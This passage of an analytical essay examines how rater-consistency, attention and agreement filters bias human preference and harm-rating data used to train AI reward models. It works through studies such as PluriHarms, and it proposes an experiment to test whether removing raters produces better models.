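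Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison. If the share of raters who call a prompt harmful varied evenly from 0 to 100% across the 150 prompts, removing a random half would flip about six verdicts. It would flip more in PluriHarms, which Li and colleagues designed to have many divisive prompts. They aimed to have 64% of the prompts at the middle three of 11 levels of harm. The 17 flips are probably still more than chance would produce, but the same filter would flip fewer verdicts in a set of everyday requests.

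Ghafouri and colleagues present the flips as a danger of using small panels. Small panels are unreliable even without a filter. If 60% of raters call a prompt harmful, two panels of five drawn at random will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. The filter, unlike this random variation, consistently shifts verdicts toward "harmful".

### What the inconsistency ratio rewards

The 13-point gap shows that a filter based on this ratio would select raters partly by opinion. The gap is weaker evidence that unstable raters are more lenient, because grading prompts by severity within a theme also raises the ratio, and raters have good reasons to do that in PluriHarms.

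Li and colleagues started with 5,692 existing prompts and had a language model write 11 variants of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. One set went from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a guide to smuggling guns. An algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, taking at most two from any set and covering a wide range of harms. The intended level of harm correlated at 0.59 with people's scores. Most themes therefore probably contain both mild and severe prompts.

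The table shows three imaginary raters who would give the same scores if asked again. Each scores five prompts about self-harm and five about personal finance, listed from mildest to most severe.

| Rater | Self-harm scores | Finance scores | Average score | Self-harm ratio | Finance ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all self-harm prompts as harmful | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 55 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
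| Grades self-harm prompts by severity | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Treats all self-harm prompts as nearly harmless | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 15 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The strictest rater has the lowest average ratio and the most lenient has the highest, although all three raters are perfectly stable. The strict rater scores self-harm far above finance, so the theme explains most of the variation in that rater's scores, whereas the lenient rater scores the two themes about the same, so the theme explains very little of the variation. The rater who grades by severity has a ratio of 1 for self-harm, which Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

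Raters like these would produce a negative correlation between the ratio and the average harm score without any instability. We can't tell from the example how much of the −0.65 arises this way. To find out, researchers could subtract the average score other raters gave each prompt from the rater's own score, then measure how much the differences vary. They should also use one set of prompts to calculate this variation and another to calculate the rater's average harm score. On a scale with fixed ends, an average close to 0 or 100 leaves little room for variation, so the two measures are related even when a rater is perfectly stable.

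If the ratio mostly reflects how people grade severity, filtering on it would remove attentive raters because they make fine distinctions, which would be a clear case of selection bias. But the PluriHarms result would then be weak evidence about filters that use repeated questions. Those filters can't be tested on this dataset because no rater scored the same prompt twice.

### Prompts that should receive the same score

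The closest thing PluriHarms has to a repeat test is three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. If the prompts in a pair are equally severe, grading by severity can't explain a large difference between their scores. The reactor and app pairs produced most of the large differences. In the third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, both prompts averaged 6.2, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

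These pairs are good evidence that some raters who passed the attention checks still give unstable scores. They don't show that these raters are more lenient, because the comparison of strict and lenient raters used the ratio instead. Three pairs are also too few to rank 100 people by stability, especially when nearly everyone scores one of the pairs close to zero.

A test with more pairs would still tend to favor strict raters, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Suppose a rater's scores vary randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. This rater's scores on two equivalent prompts will differ by more than 30 points about 29% of the time. If the scores vary by the same amount around 95 but can't go above 100, this happens only about 12% of the time.

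Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs in which they judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In 31 of 392 comparisons (8%), a rater scored the more harmful prompt at least 15 points lower. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A careful rater would probably not give those scores, so reversals like this are better evidence of carelessness than a high ratio is. Some other reversals are more debatable. The most common, at 11%, involved two questions about self-injury that differed mainly in whether the user claimed to want to avoid the risks. A rater who distrusts such claims could reasonably ignore them or even count them against the user.

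### Agreement filters and known spammers

Filters that remove raters for disagreeing with others are more common than consistency checks. Fleisig and colleagues tested how three of these filters (Cohen's kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE) affect the labels in the two datasets they found with known spammers. One was DICES-350, where they counted the 19 of 123 raters who had been removed as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 MTurk workers, including 40 spammers, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork. Both datasets cover subjects on which sincere people disagree, though neither contains comparisons of chatbot answers.

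For each filter, the researchers removed more and more of the lowest-scoring raters. At each step, they counted how many raters the filter had classified correctly and compared the remaining raters' average answers with those of the genuine raters. They also removed raters at random as a baseline.

A project that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the MTurk workers correctly, because that many are genuine. A filter can do better only by removing more spammers than genuine raters. On the MTurk survey, none of the filters did this at any cutoff. On DICES, kappa and MACE did so when they removed less than 10% of raters, and they worked best at 2 to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly became worse than removing nobody. The DICES result may overstate how well the filters work, because the dataset's creators treated unusual disagreement as one reason to suspect a rater.

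All three filters eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters. On the MTurk survey, this error changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES, the error grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other two filters.

Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing less than 5% of raters with these methods. That is about six people in DICES and ten in the MTurk survey. Even if everyone removed were a spammer, 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey would remain.

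The filters also tended to make opinion look more uniform. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and highest when people divide evenly among the options. Entropy generally fell as the filters removed more people, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth. A developer might take the increased agreement for better data, even though many of the people removed sincerely disagreed with the majority.

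The filters performed poorly partly because they were designed for spammers who answer erratically. Most of the known spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out were less random than genuine raters and gave nearly the same answer every time. Suppose that on each item, 70% of raters answer "safe". Someone who always clicks "safe" without reading will match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. A stricter person who reads carefully and calls half the items unsafe will match a randomly chosen rater only 50% of the time, and so will look like the worse rater.

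Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this problem by testing the filters on artificial spammers. All three filters detected spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, MACE identified every one of them in DICES, but kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody. On the MTurk survey, all three did worse than removing nobody. The same answer was the most common one for most of the survey's questions, so MACE rated these spammers as highly competent.

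These filters measure agreement between raters, so the experiment doesn't show how a filter for self-consistency would perform. But it suggests that a repeat test would miss the spammers who stood out, because they nearly always gave the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues propose adding other evidence, such as timing and questions with known answers, and acknowledge that some people in their datasets may have been wrongly labeled as spammers.

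### Attitudes of inattentive survey respondents

In *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019) used attention checks to identify inattentive people in an online political survey. They found that ignoring attentiveness gave a biased picture of important political attitudes and behavior. People who failed the checks were more often young or less educated. They also answered faster, reported more non-attitudes and made less consistent choices. This suggests that attention checks and consistency checks would remove some of the same people, at least in political surveys.

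But inattentive people can give different answers without holding different opinions. Alvarez and colleagues also found bias in list experiments, which researchers use to ask about sensitive subjects. Typically, half the respondents see four ordinary statements and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

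People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, and the difference of 0.5 looks like a rate of 50%. If the true rate is 10% and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. Removing the people who answered at random would correct the estimate, provided the sensitive statement applies to them at the same rate as to everyone else.

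In the Orange County survey, also covered in *Survey Attention and Self-Reported Political Behavior*, researchers could use voting records to separate errors from real differences. No official record shows how harmful a prompt is, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence whether a rater's leniency is sincere. In PluriHarms, the attention checks and the scores for obvious prompts suggest that much of the leniency is sincere.

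### Why demographic weights would not repair the bias

If a developer removed the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters, weighting the rest by age, sex and education would probably correct little of the 6.6-point shift. The bias depends on the covariance between a rater's judgment, Y, and whether the rater passes, S. If we group raters who share the same recorded traits, this covariance has two parts:

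Cov(Y, S) = covariance between the groups' average judgments and their pass rates + average covariance of Y and S within the groups

Weighting by those traits corrects only the bias from differences in pass rates between groups. That bias is probably small, because none of the recorded traits significantly predicted the inconsistency ratio. Most of the bias then comes from who is removed within each group. For example, among women of the same age and education, the more lenient are more likely to be removed, and giving the remaining women extra weight doesn't correct for that.

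The study was too small to rule out moderate differences between groups, but we can estimate how much of the bias weighting might correct. Li and colleagues found that recorded traits explained 2.3% of the variation in individual harm scores. Most of that variation comes from differences between prompts, so the same traits may explain around 15% of the variation in raters' average scores, assuming standard deviations of 35 points for individual scores and 14 for raters' averages. The reported results imply a correlation of about 0.47 between passing and a rater's average score. If the traits also explain 5% of the variation in who passes, weighting could correct at most √(0.15 × 0.05)/0.47, or about 18%, of the bias. The correction would reach that maximum, 1.2 of the 6.6 points, only if the same combination of traits predicts both passing and harsh judgments.

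Weighting could increase the bias. Women in PluriHarms had somewhat higher inconsistency ratios than men, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Li and colleagues found that women tended to give higher harm scores. A filter based on the ratio might therefore remove more women, and giving the remaining women extra weight to compensate would raise an average that was already too high. Suppose women score prompts 5 points higher than men on average, and the filter reduces their share of raters from 50% to 40%. Weighting by sex would then add 0.5 points to the bias.

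Weighting is more likely to help after an attention check, because recorded traits such as education often predict who fails. Even then, it corrects only the first part of the covariance.

A project could record the inconsistency ratio and treat it as another trait, but this wouldn't help if the filter used a strict cutoff, because no one above the cutoff would remain in the data to be given extra weight. Heckman's model would need an instrument, and PluriHarms has no obvious one.

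## Whether removing inconsistent data makes better models

A filter that changes the labels may still be worth using if it leads to better models. Several teams have trained models on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same preference data, and the models trained on cleaned data have usually done better. But nearly all the teams removed individual comparisons instead of raters, and they mostly measured success with AI judges similar to those used to pick which comparisons to remove.

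### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on each version of the data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a chatbot to favor the chosen answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the original data. A reward model not used in the cleaning also scored the answers.

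The best method used a committee of six public reward models. It removed a comparison when more than half of the committee scored the rejected answer higher. The average reward rose from 6.0 to 7.3 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 6.3 to 8.5 on a safety dataset. The gains on the other two datasets were much smaller. When Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other training algorithms, the method raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset.

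The other methods did less well than the main measure suggests. The win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the new model's answer was at least as good as the old model's, exceeded 50% in 45 of 52 combinations of method and dataset, but the average reward rose in only 22. The win-tie rate can exceed 50% without any improvement because it counts ties in the new model's favor. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each has a win-tie rate of 65%. For methods with an adjustable cutoff, Yeh and Li also tried several cutoffs and reported the best result. They did not compare the cleaned datasets with random subsets of the same size.

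Yeh and Li's results also suggest that wrong labels were not the only problem with the comparisons the committee rejected. If raters had just clicked the wrong answer, reversing the label should work at least as well as removing the comparison. But reversing the rejected labels made the model worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, and on the safety dataset the average reward fell from 6.3 to 3.2. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected comparisons from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as greetings and vague questions. As with the greetings in PRISM, this is a reason to remove the prompts rather than the raters who judged them.

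### Filtering the users of a chat product

*Users as Annotators* describes the only one of these experiments that removed people. It concerns the comparisons that chat products sometimes ask ordinary users to make. A developer can't easily hide attention checks among a user's own questions, so the method shows each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It then estimates the user's attentiveness, η, from how often the user picks the stronger model:

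P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among attentive people. If μ is 0.74, someone who picks the stronger model 62% of the time appears to have an η of 0.5, and someone who picks it half the time appears to have an η of zero. Under the formula, the second person must be clicking at random, but they may instead sincerely like something about the weaker model's answers, such as their brevity.

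The experiment couldn't test for the second explanation either, because it had no human users. The researchers simulated 400 users who chose according to a reward model when attentive and at random otherwise. They then removed the 20% who seemed least attentive and trained a chatbot on the remaining choices. In all eight setups, the chatbot's win rate over its untrained version was 1 to 8 points higher with the filter than without it. But the same reward model that supplied the simulated users' preferences also judged the chatbot's responses.

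Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which don't involve that reward model, also rose in most setups, by at most 3 points. This is decent evidence that removing random choices helps when every attentive user wants the same thing. The method also depends on a clear difference between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering brought no improvement, although removing the users who were actually least attentive would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

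### Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on most of Anthropic-HH and used it to score both answers in every pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps in score, and used the new model to train a chatbot.

Lin and colleagues prefer to train on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, because most pairs have only one label and a single label is more accurate for those pairs. If 60% of people would choose A, one label records that share as either 100% or 0%. Estimating the true share to within 10 points could take as many as 97 labels per pair.

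The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to the one that the original rater had chosen.

| Chatbot | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset | Pairs kept in large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

This test is better than most because it compares the filter with random subsets, which the filter beat by 6 to 9 points. Lin and colleagues picked the best subset of each kind after seeing the results, so the gains over using all pairs are probably somewhat too high. For Mistral, even removing 40% of the data at random seemed to add more than 4 points.

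However, the filtered reward models predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the unfiltered ones. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model assigns to the rater's choice, did rise, but this can happen without any better predictions. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of pairs. If its scores for the two answers always differ by 1, its calibrated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%. If they always differ by 3, its calibrated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%, even though it makes just as many mistakes. A difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, would match 70% accuracy, so a model whose scores differ by 3 is badly overconfident.

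A filter that removes close calls is likely to make a reward model overconfident, for the same reason that removing wavering raters makes preferences look stronger than they are. Lin and colleagues suspect that when they used their strictest filters, the reward model learned a simplified version of what people prefer.

### Cleaning at a larger scale

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million on which reward models and AI judges mostly agreed. Few of the 40 million had human labels. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons did not improve on the starting model, but adding cleaned ones did.

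A smaller test within the project is more informative about raters. The same people checked three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. When the raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they had a detailed procedure, search engines and AI assistants as well. Since the raters were the same each time, a project with poor labels may gain more from giving raters better instructions and tools than from replacing them. But several of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, where search engines help much more than they would on questions of taste.

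*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) replaces the human labels. A very small language model labeled the Anthropic-HH comparisons, and the researchers trained a larger model on the 30% it labeled most confidently. The larger model scored 67.7% on a measure based on a separate reward model, compared with 64.4% after training on human labels. The small model may have learned raters' typical preferences and left out their mistakes, but it may also have left out their unusual preferences, and this measure can't distinguish the two. The reliability weighting in Huang and colleagues' RGPO, which also improved most benchmark results, has the same ambiguity.

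### The 2024 committee study

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same research group as *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced many of these ideas. It compared the labels in Anthropic-HH with the rankings of eight reward models. No model's ranking matched the label in 7% of comparisons, and only one to three models' rankings did in another 19%.

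The researchers then asked three people to judge 160 of these comparisons again, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Where all eight models and most of the three people opposed the original label, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In the other comparisons, people often disagreed because their tastes or standards differed. Yeh and colleagues therefore kept most of the subjective comparisons. They reversed the labels that no model supported and removed the harmlessness comparisons whose labels few models supported, which by their figures came to about 8% of the dataset. GPT-4o judged the resulting chatbot at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts.

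They also reported that accuracy rose from 72% for the model trained on the original data to 83% for the model trained on the cleaned data, each "on its test set". If that phrase means they cleaned the second test set too, most of the gain could come from changing the test. For example, suppose a model is right on 72 of 100 original comparisons. If its answers already match the committee's on all 7 labels that the method reverses, and it is right on 4 of the 8 comparisons that the method removes, it would be right on 72 − 4 + 7 = 75 of the 92 cleaned comparisons, or about 82%, without any retraining.

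### By whose standard the models improved

The other experiments avoided this particular problem, but most of them still relied on AI systems at both ends.

| Study | What chose the data | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li, best method | Six reward models | GPT-4o and other reward models |
| *Users as Annotators* | Estimated attentiveness of simulated users | The reward model behind the simulated users, plus standard tests |
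| Lin and colleagues | A reward model trained on the same dataset | GPT-4 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Eight reward models | GPT-4o, another reward model and test labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Reward models, AI judges and some human checks | Public benchmarks |

A different reward model is a less independent judge than it seems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on the leading benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li drew their committee from that benchmark's leaderboard. If the committee and the judge have both learned to prefer cautious answers, removing votes for blunt ones will raise the score, whichever the public prefers. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgments on 50 prompts and found good agreement, but a sample that small can't show whether GPT-4o also agrees with people whose views are unusual. They accept that cleaning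 may remove minority viewpoints, and that without a ground truth they can't measure how often it removes good data.

Human test labels have the same problem if they come only from people who passed the filter. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 45 prefer a cautious one. A quality filter removes 25 of the 55 and 5 of the 45, leaving 30 who prefer the blunt answer and 40 who prefer the cautious one. A reward model trained on everyone's labels will favor the blunt answer, and one trained on the filtered labels will favor the cautious one. Test labels from the remaining 70 raters will also favor the cautious answer, so the second model will match them better.

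| Training data | Accuracy on raters who passed | Accuracy on raters who failed | Accuracy on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 66.4% | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| Only raters who passed | 73.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% |

A developer who tests only on the raters who passed will see accuracy rise by 7 points, but accuracy falls by 5 points on the whole population's choices and by 33 points on the choices of the raters who failed. The filter would also seem to help if the developer tested each model on the kind of data it was trained on, because the filtered model would score 73.6% and the unfiltered model 72.5%.

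Testing on everyone isn't necessarily fair either. If the 25 people who chose bluntness were bots that always picked the shorter answer, the second model would be better, and its lower score when tested on everyone would only show that it matched the bots' choices less often. Deciding which model is better requires knowing what the people who failed really prefer.

### Results for the people removed

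None of the studies discussed here scores a reward model separately for the raters whom a filter removed. A project that kept those raters' answers could easily do so, and Raj's work on PRISM already reported results for each rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues make the strongest case that inconsistent answers damage preference data, but they don't claim that removing those answers produces better models. They call the effect of filtering or weighting on reward models an open question and accept that inconsistency may have a negligible effect on finished models.

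### An experiment that could settle the question

A deciding experiment would apply the usual checks but delete nothing. Suppose 1,000 people drawn at random from the public each compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers, including some repeats. The developer would train reward models on five versions of the data, starting from the same base model each time:

- every answer
- only the answers of people who passed the checks
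- a random subset of all the answers, as small as the filtered set
- the filtered answers, corrected by weighting or by Heckman's method
- every answer, with separate preferences and a separate noise level for each rater

The random subset separates the effect of removing particular raters from the effect of having less data. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

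The test would use a second random sample of people, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They would take the same checks, and the developer would report results for those who passed, those who failed and the whole sample. In the example above, about 1,600 independent test choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point loss across the whole sample. The developer should also compare predicted vote shares with actual ones, because accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first.

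The developer could measure the people who failed more carefully by inviting them to supervised sessions, paying them for their time instead of per judgment, and having them judge the same pairs on several days with the answers in a different order. Some people who passed should attend the same sessions, in case supervision itself changes what people choose. If the verdicts of those who failed move toward the verdicts of those who passed, the check mostly removed carelessness, but if they stay about where they were, it removed real opinions.

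Very mild preferences would be the hardest to detect. People for whom two options differ in value by 0.5 repeat 53% of their choices, so distinguishing a group of them from random choosers would take about 2,200 repeated pairs. That is manageable with 200 people judging 11 repeated pairs each, but 11 pairs are far too few to classify any one person.

Finally, the developer would train a chatbot with each reward model and have members of the second sample compare the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. Training can magnify small differences between reward models, so two with similar accuracy could produce noticeably different chatbots. At the 50 cents per judgment that Ghafouri and colleagues assume, the 50,000 training comparisons would cost $25,000. The supervised sessions would cost more per answer but involve far fewer people.
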